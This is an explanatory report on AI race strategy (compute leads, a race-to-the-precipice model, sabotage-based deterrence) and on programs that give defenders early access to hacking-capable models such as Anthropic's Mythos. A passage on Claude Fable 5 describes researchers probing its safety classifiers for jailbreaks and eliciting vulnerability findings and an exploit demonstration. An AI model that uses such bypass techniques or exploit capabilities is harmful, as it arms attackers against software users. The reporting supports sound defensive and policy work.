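Avi Parrack, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the United States can slow down anyway without falling behind, because its real advantage is in computing power. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese rival. Experiments often have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so research doesn't speed up in proportion. Parrack estimates that the American company does research about 1.9 times as fast as its rival when their models are equally good. If it let China catch up, it could match China's speed with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety and security.

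The larger advantage is in running AI. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9, and China spends half its unit on research. If an American company matches that half, the United States has 8.5 units left for running AI, 17 times China's 0.5. Parrack suggests this could be enough to run several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker and still leave plenty for the economy.

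This is a better argument for the entente than the lead in models, but it works only if the chip controls hold, American companies agree to slow down together or their government makes them, and quantity matters more than quality. The last condition would fail if one side's model suddenly leapt ahead. Parrack also warns that a lead is illusory if a spy can copy a model's weights or a key research idea overnight. American companies are not on course to withstand theft by a determined government, so part of any pause would have to be used to improve security.

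Slowing down may also delay a company less than it seems. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months in 2026. A company that avoids such setbacks by working more carefully might finish just as soon.

### A model of the race

Aschenbrenner and Tegmark both make claims about how racers behave under pressure. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of that behavior, and the model partly supports each of them.

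Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, the others get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1, which is roughly the view of someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be no better than extinction.

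Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows even its own capability. Both have chosen safety s, and one considers cutting its own by 0.01. The cut raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s, so the gain is 0.01 × s. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster, a loss of 0.01 × ½. The gain exceeds the loss as long as s is above ½, so both teams settle at s = ½, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25. If both could commit to complete safety, each would expect 0.5, so the race leaves both worse off by their own standards.

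The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk here, and so, more surprisingly, does more knowledge. A team that knows it is weak takes larger risks to compensate, and one that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. A larger μ lowers the risk because skill then counts for more and teams gain less from recklessness. With two teams, full enmity and full information, doubling μ to 2 lowers the risk from 67 to 42 percent.

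With full information, a larger lead also lets the leader choose more safety. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To catch up, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is its enmity toward the leader. It will leave the leader alone as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means that s is no greater than Δ/e. So the leader can maintain a level of safety equal to its lead divided by its rival's enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

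In this model, Aschenbrenner is right that a larger lead makes the leader safer. But if a coalition doubles its lead from 0.25 to 0.5 through measures that also raise its rival's enmity from 0.5 to 1, its safety stays at 0.5. Chip controls and talk of an "eternal 1991" could easily have both effects. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams. The entente would do this among its members, which reduces the number of racers, but would do the opposite with China.

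The percentages mean little because nobody can measure μ or e for a real country. The model also assumes that enough precaution always makes AI completely safe. Tegmark doubts this, and if he is right, even a leader with a huge advantage faces a disaster. The teams in the model also cannot make agreements or check on each other. This omission matters for the finding about knowledge, because governments would need to know a lot about each other's projects before they could trust a promise to slow down.

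### Would rivals allow a lead?

The teams in the model can only speed up their own work, but a real government could also sabotage the leader's. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would sabotage any state that made a serious bid to dominate the world through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

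They argue that a state making such a bid might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control, in which case its rivals would survive only if it let them. A rival that expects either outcome has good reason to act first. It could secretly interfere with a training run, launch a cyberattack on a data center, or, as a last resort, bomb it. They conclude that this threat would deter any state from trying. The paper cites precedents for acting before a rival becomes too strong. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program.

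The three writers believe that MAIM already describes the AI powers' situation, and that it could be stable if governments maintained it. They want states to tell each other in advance which steps would provoke which responses. They also want states to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to let rivals see enough of what happens inside that they don't panic. The strategy also includes keeping AI chips from terrorists and competing hard in the ordinary economy. It rules out only the decisive advantage that Amodei and Aschenbrenner want.

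The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on detection, because a missile launch is unmistakable while a government can't easily tell from outside what a rival's developers are training in a data center. Progress may also come from a better design that requires no new construction, and Z.AI says it has found one of this kind. If AI can improve itself quickly, the dangerous period might be over before a rival's spies could report it.

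It is also unclear which step counts as a bid for dominance. Amodei says that AI across the industry is already starting to build its successors, which sounds a lot like what MAIM is supposed to deter. Either China doesn't regard this as a bid for dominance, or it is unwilling to risk responding, or it has responded in secret. The theory is hard to test because it is compatible with each of these.

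Sabotage also achieves less than a nuclear strike and may be nearly as risky. Spoiling a training run delays the leader by weeks or months, and the leader can restart from a copy stored elsewhere. Bombing a data center might stop the work for longer, but it would be an act of war against a nuclear power. An American president might reasonably doubt that China would take that step over a computer program, and the threat would then fail to deter the United States. Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that nuclear deterrence has always relied on threats that it would be mad to carry out, and that a small chance of war is enough to make leaders cautious.

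A country that secured its AI well would also weaken the threat of sabotage that is supposed to restrain it. Parrack wants American companies to protect their models from Chinese spies, and the three writers want better protection against theft too, but the same guards and isolated networks would keep out saboteurs. The threat would also restrain the United States less than China. With nine times China's computing power, the United States could lose several data centers and still be ahead, while China could spare only a few.

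## How do AI developers give software defenders a head start?

An AI company often has a model that is months ahead of anything attackers can use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now use some of that time to let defenders find and fix software flaws with their strongest models, or tools built on them, before models with similar skills become widely available. The best-known program, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), began on April 7, 2026, and let selected organizations use a model that Anthropic had decided not to release.

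### From a flaw to an installed repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, for example to read private data or crash a machine. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's developers don't know about, so they have had zero days to fix it.

Suppose a researcher suspects a vulnerability in a program that plays video. The researcher first tries to reproduce the flaw, because many suspected flaws are false alarms, then judges how much damage an attacker could do with it and checks whether someone has already fixed it. Next, the researcher writes privately to the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code. They write a patch (a correction to the code), test that it doesn't break anything else, and release it. Everyone who uses the program then has to install the new version.

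Coordinated disclosure means telling the maintainers about a flaw first and publishing the details once they have had time to act. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), the usual convention is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. If the maintainers of the video program learned of the flaw on March 1 and released a patch two weeks later, the researcher would publish in late April. A hospital that installs updates every six months might still be running the old version then.

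AI now does most of the work of finding software flaws. Anthropic's researchers described serious flaws that Claude Mythos Preview, the withheld model, had discovered, nearly all without human guidance. The model also estimates how severe each flaw is. Many companies in Project Glasswing use it to write patches and to check new code before release.

People still do much of the rest, especially for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Six outside security firms reproduce most of the findings that Anthropic investigates in this software and reassess their severity. This takes time, but it is meant to avoid adding to the flood of poor AI-written bug reports that maintainers were already receiving. Even so, some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches. By November 2, Anthropic (2026)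 had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source projects and knew of patches for 629.

Installing patches is the step that AI has changed least. Anthropic advises organizations to test and install patches faster, and to use protections that work before a patch arrives, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic built Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model, not a hacking tool. The company attributes the model's security skills to its ability to write and reason about code, so its dangerous hacking skills are hard to separate from its useful coding skills.

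In a few weeks of testing, Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model could also find ways to exploit many of these flaws. Anthropic thought that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop customers from misusing such a model, so it gave the model to defenders while it worked on better safeguards.

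In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the program a fantastic PR move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while refusing to release details.

Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that nobody has fixed. For many of these flaws, it published a cryptographic hash of its report, which is a short fingerprint of the text. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic had it in April. But outsiders can't judge a report's quality until it is released.

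Anthropic partly agrees with Schneier about other models. It says many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, though they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks. That result supports Anthropic's claim about exploitation more than its claim about finding flaws. If attackers can already find plenty of flaws with other models, withholding Mythos Preview gives defenders a smaller advantage than Anthropic's announcement suggested.

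### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic's launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Most make products that other people use, so a small group can protect a great many users. For example, a fix to the core of Linux can protect most of the world's servers once their owners install it.

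Partners may use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. They can use it to examine programs without seeing the source code, secure the laptops and phones that connect to their networks, and run penetration tests, which are authorized mock attacks.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After the credits run out, partners pay $25 for every million tokens the model reads and $125 for every million it writes (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source groups. Of this, $2.5 million went to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

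In return, partners share what they learn with one another as far as they can. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on the lessons and any fixes it could disclose. It also planned to write recommendations with security organizations, and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the program. They had asked for this confidentiality, according to Tech Brew, but it limited how much outsiders could benefit. If a company finds a new kind of mistake in its own code, sharing it might help others who have made the same one. In May, Anthropic began letting partners share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they follow the usual disclosure rules (Quartz, 2026).

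### From invitations to applications

Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing on June 2. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that an attack on most of them would affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

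Two hundred organizations is still a small number compared with the hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expects will need the most advanced tools.

In August, Anthropic began to offer the results of Claude Mythos 5's work without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from letting someone give the model instructions. A company can use a security product that runs the model in the background and returns a list of suggested patches. An attacker who bought the product could not ask it for a working exploit. Anthropic built this into Claude Security, its tool for scanning a customer's code, and invited other security companies to do the same in their products. It also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that repair open-source software.

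Since October 6, defenders have been able to apply for direct access through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has three levels:

- Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malicious software and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply with a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organizations that carry out authorized mock attacks. They must show evidence of their work, run background checks, and limit access to 75 people.
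- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and the networks that carry payments between banks. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and allows up to 25 users. Existing Glasswing members move to this level.

At every level, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference and damage to physical equipment, among other things. Approval normally covers only work on the applicant's own systems, and a firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

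### The public release of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, nine weeks after it announced Glasswing, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that Anthropic removes in some areas for approved users of Mythos 5.

The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and answers. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like an attempt at distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The company also began keeping business customers' data from these models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many separate requests.

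Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some dangerous ones. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous one would have to look very innocent to get through. A programmer fixing an ordinary bug may therefore get the weaker model. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outside researchers who were offered rewards found no universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole range of forbidden abilities, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test.

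The timing is a reason for some caution. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later, it judged its own safeguards robust enough. It had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before the launch, so the work may have been nearly finished, but outsiders will find it hard to rely on a public assessment that changes so quickly.

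Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from both models. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The shutdown meant that approved defenders also lost access to Mythos 5.

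The government was responding to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic said that much weaker models could produce the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. These were American organizations, and Glasswing's foreign members had to wait longer. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

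Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It has since promised US officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards so they can run their own tests before release.

Safeguards now matter more to this strategy than keeping a model private. In results Anthropic published with *Claude Mythos 5.2* in November, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 81.3 percent on a test of rediscovering known flaws, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3 percent. Anyone can use Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, so the classifiers are the main thing stopping an attacker with an ordinary account from using comparable skills.

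### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI opened its program to more people from the start. It began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and expanded it a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what a model can do toward checking who is using it. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and wanted to make its tools as widely available as it could without enabling misuse.

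Approved users face fewer refusals when they do legitimate security work. They could also get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the model that OpenAI had trained further for defense. According to TestingCatalog, individuals apply through ChatGPT and companies through OpenAI's sales staff. The most permissive version went first to vetted security companies, organizations and researchers. OpenAI still restricts approved users' requests if they could enable real harm. It also gave American and British government testers access to examine the model's abilities and safeguards.

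OpenAI also has an agent for repairing software, which it introduced as Aardvark in October 2025 and later renamed Codex Security. It studies a project's code and works out what an attacker might want from it, then checks the code for weaknesses. It tries to confirm each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the program and drafts a patch for a person to review. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that its agents find in other people's software.

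Google has concentrated on tools that do a particular job. Google itself runs Big Sleep, an agent that looks for unknown flaws. SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind's New AI Agent Finds and Fixes Vulnerabilities* recounts that Big Sleep discovered a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and thwarted attackers' efforts to exploit it. A head start should let defenders stop attacks this way, although here they seem to have been only slightly ahead.

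CodeMender, which Popa and Flynn (2025) introduced for Google DeepMind, traces a fault to its cause and writes a patch. Automatic checks then test whether the patch solves the problem, leaves the program working as intended and follows the project's style. According to SecurityBrief US, only patches that pass reach a human reviewer. Google has also connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source programs by feeding them huge numbers of unusual inputs. Maintainers now receive a finished patch to consider instead of a bug report, which helps with fixing bugs, the step that has become the bottleneck.

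Google began offering CodeMender to business customers in July 2026 (Tarre, 2026, *Google launches CodeMender to scan & fix vulnerabilities*). According to IT Brief New Zealand, Google keeps none of the customer's source code. This protects trade secrets but leaves Google with less material for spotting misuse than Anthropic's 30-day record provides.

| Program | Who gets access | Who decides | What keeps the capability from others |
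|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos models | Vetted organizations and, since October, verified individuals | Anthropic, with the US government at the highest level | Identity checks, limits on use, stored records |
| Anthropic's Fable models | The public | Anthropic, though the government has intervened | Classifiers that pass risky requests to a weaker model |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified individuals and security teams | OpenAI | Identity checks, monitoring, remaining refusals |
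| Google's Big Sleep | Google's own researchers | Google | Outsiders get reports of flaws and never use the agent |
| Google's CodeMender | Business customers, and open-source projects through OSS-Fuzz | Google | The tool is built to return findings and patches |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs have grown more alike since April. Anthropic started with a short list of invited organizations and now accepts applications from individuals. If either company loosens its rules enough to admit a small town's water company, it also becomes more likely to admit an attacker with convincing documents.

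### Using the interval

Developers run all these programs because they expect the capability to spread. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Nobody can keep the capability from attackers forever, but defenders who start earlier can remove many of the flaws that attackers would otherwise find.

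The argument also depends on the danger being temporary. Anthropic expects developers to eventually run these models on all new code and catch most flaws before release, much as in Vitalik Buterin's thought experiment about a perfect bug finder. The danger comes before then, while old software is still full of flaws and AI can find them faster than people can repair them.

Whether six months is enough depends on the slowest step. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview has found. Users customarily get another 45 days to install the patch, so the whole process takes about two months, and a flaw reported in the first four months could get through it in time. But if checking and queues add another three months, only flaws reported in the first month would get through in time. Beyond a certain point, finding more flaws earlier helps less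 than hiring people to fix them. Anthropic has said it will gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities toward repairing them.

### What the developers gain

Restricted access also lets developers sell a model that would be too risky to release publicly. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security company whose competitor has access to Mythos has a strong reason to seek it too.

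Anthropic's credits work partly as a free trial. They probably cost the company less than their face value, and organizations that build their security work around Claude are likely to keep paying after the credits run out. Anthropic bills Claude Security scans as ordinary usage, and every outside security product that relies on Mythos brings it more revenue. The program also supports Anthropic's political case. When the company announced it, it argued that the new capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, the aim of Dario Amodei's entente.

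OpenAI wins business customers through its vetted program. Google offers CodeMender through its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which gives businesses a reason to move more of their work there. All three companies sell AI defenses, so they benefit when customers believe that AI attacks are coming soon and that only AI can stop them, though this belief may well be correct.

Some safeguards serve two purposes. Fable's classifiers divert suspected distillation, which makes it harder to train a copy that lacks safeguards and harder for competitors to catch up with Anthropic.

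## Has the head start made software safer?

Defenders have used AI to fix thousands of software flaws in 2026, so some software is safer than it would otherwise have been. It is hard to tell how much safer, because companies made most of the known repairs in their own code, where outsiders can't check them, and nobody has measured how many attacks the repairs prevented. Outsiders can check open-source software, and by November its maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

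### A contest with planted flaws

The cleanest test came before Project Glasswing. DARPA, a research agency of the US military, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built AI systems that find and patch flaws without human help. For the final, in August 2025, the organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, so they could count the ones the systems missed, which nobody can do with ordinary software.

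The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 percent. The teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. A flaw counted as found if any of the seven systems found it, so a single system would probably score lower.

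The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted. Twelve were in programs written in Java and six in programs written in C, the language of most operating systems. The teams produced 11 patches for these flaws, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists all 11 under Java.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. A task is any successful submission, such as a demonstration that a flaw is real, so this is not the cost of a repair. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. One team working alone would probably have spent less per repair, because all seven were searching the same code.

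DARPA then offered the finalists prizes for using their systems on important open-source software. The finalists had found 83 flaws by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports. A month later, Glasswing began finding far more flaws.

### What Glasswing found and what people fixed

Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Anthropic gave some examples in May. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

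Outsiders can't verify most of the partners' results, because companies often patch their own software without announcing each flaw. But outsiders can follow the open-source part of the program, for which Anthropic publishes running totals. The May figures come from Anthropic's first published counts, and the November figures come from its latest dashboard.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
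|---|---|---|
| Suspected by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to 4,500. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, since some reports are mistaken and others describe flaws that maintainers have good reason to leave unpatched.

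By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94 percent. The confirmed flaws include flaws that others had already reported and some that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The rate may not hold for the 31,590 findings the firms had not reviewed, because Anthropic sends the most serious-looking findings for review first.

Patrick Garrity of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck has tracked the program since April and is unimpressed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that this is the number of flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the total of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number is therefore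 the better measure of repairs.

Garrity's criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) looks at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. The maintainers, who knew the software, therefore gave lower ratings to more than two in five of the flaws that Claude marked as serious. A maintainer with little time can't rely on Claude's rating to decide what to fix first.

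### Was it the model or the money?

Glasswing gave defenders a new model and a lot of money to run it, so its results don't show how much the model itself contributed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tried to work this out from the public evidence available in June. It treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

There is clear evidence that AI is getting better at exploiting software. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests of hacking ability into one scale and found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

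The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's count of serious flaws published by 21 notable organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Mythos Preview seems to explain the increase, but Anthropic also funded the search with credits, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports this doubt. Experts had examined its code unusually closely, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Mozilla's experience suggests a bigger improvement, though Mozilla may have searched harder the second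 time.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better than earlier models. Garrity's figures show that its judgment of severity still needed much improvement. But fewer false alarms would save defenders a lot of work, because they spend so much of their time checking reports.

If the model's biggest advance was in writing exploits, the money and attention that came with Glasswing may have helped defenders as much as exclusive access did.

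### Why repairs fall behind

A company can search for flaws faster by renting more computers to run more copies of a model. But checking and repairing the flaws takes people who know the program, and many important projects have only a few volunteers.

Backlogs build up at both stages. By November, reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and Anthropic had passed 1,862 of them to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known, but Anthropic says many real flaws have gone unreported because it has not had the capacity to report them.

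Repairs go much faster when the people who find the flaws also control the code. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). AI can help with repairs when a company has paid staff to review and install them.

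As AI has improved, open-source maintainers have gone from receiving mostly worthless AI-written reports to receiving good ones, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). But a good report can be more work than a bad one, because the maintainer can't just delete it. A plausible but mistaken report may be the worst kind. Stenberg's team spent hours on the five curl findings and ended up with one minor flaw.

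Later reports to curl were not much more successful. VulnCheck says the project rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner because they did not describe vulnerabilities, accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess the other nine. Cornelißen writes that since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- or medium-severity flaws only in public, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. The change is meant to save time for serious flaws.

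Anthropic's scanning service, which began in October, lets projects request reports that no person has reviewed. Projects get these reports without waiting for outside review, but their maintainers have to check them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It is therefore a poor fit for a project with one exhausted volunteer, which may need help most.

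Maintainers will soon have less time as well. From January 1, 2027, Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that different people using AI increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is less likely to stay secret for 90 days. The company acknowledges that this may put more pressure on maintainers, and promises to include a patch or workaround where possible and to allow more time for flaws that people can't fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

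VulnCheck's figures fit Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic's ledger listed two duplicate findings in September and more than 1,600 in November. Part of this jump may be bookkeeping, since Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches. But Garrity had also found 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them. A long queue gives other people time to find the same flaws, and some of them may be attackers.

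### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical example shows how these delays use up a head start. Suppose defenders have 1,000 serious flaws to fix, maintainers patch eight a day, and 60 percent of installations apply each patch. Suppose also that the head start lasts 63 days, the time between the launch of Glasswing and the public release of Claude Fable 5.

flaws patched = 8 × 63 = 504

protection = 504 × 0.60 ≈ 302

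This gives the same protection as if everyone had closed 302 flaws and left the other 698 open. The three numbers are multiplied, so raising any one of them by a tenth adds the equivalent of about 30 more closed flaws.

If everyone installed the patches, protection would rise to 504. If maintainers worked twice as fast or had twice as long, they could patch all 1,000 flaws, and protection would rise to 600, the most that additional patching alone could achieve.

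This assumes that people install a patch on the day it comes out. If they take 30 days, only the patches released in the first 33 days are installed when the head start ends. The last column of the table shows the effect of this delay.

| Change | Flaws patched | Protection with immediate installation | Protection if installation takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 504 | 302 | 158 |
| Everyone installs the patches | 504 | 504 | 264 |
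| Maintainers patch 16 a day | 1,000 | 600 | 317 |
| The head start lasts 126 days | 1,000 | 600 | 461 |

With the delay, a longer head start helps most, because every added day after the first 30 counts in full. But defenders have little control over how long the head start lasts, since that depends on when somebody else releases a similar model. Faster patching is the best change they can make themselves, and it keeps helping after the head start ends. At eight patches a day, maintainers would then need another 62 days to finish the list, while at 16 they would already be done.

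Eight a day is optimistic for open-source software, where maintainers have averaged about three a day, counting flaws of every severity. The calculation also treats every flaw as equally useful to an attacker. But an attacker may need only one way in, so a hospital that fixes six of its ten serious flaws could still be nearly as easy to break into as before.

### How long the head start lasted

The head start over other closed models was short. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came out in April, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. GPT-5.5 was close to an early version of Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI found that the version Glasswing's partners received was much better at writing exploits.

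Open-weight models matter more here because users can remove their safeguards. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The gap may have been even smaller for finding flaws alone. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at finding flaws and investigating attacks.

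Its successor, GLM-5.3, came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits too, succeeding in 50 of 410 attempts to Mythos Preview's 56 (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Axios reported on August 14 that Z.ai considered the model dangerous enough to hold back its weights for two weeks (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). During that time Z.ai tested it with vetted security partners, then published the weights under a license that lets almost anyone use them (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

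Defenders therefore had a little under five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of an open-weight model with similar skills. The open-weight model arrived less than three months after Anthropic forecast a wait of six to 12 months. In five months, maintainers could patch every flaw in the example at eight patches a day, but fewer than half at three a day.

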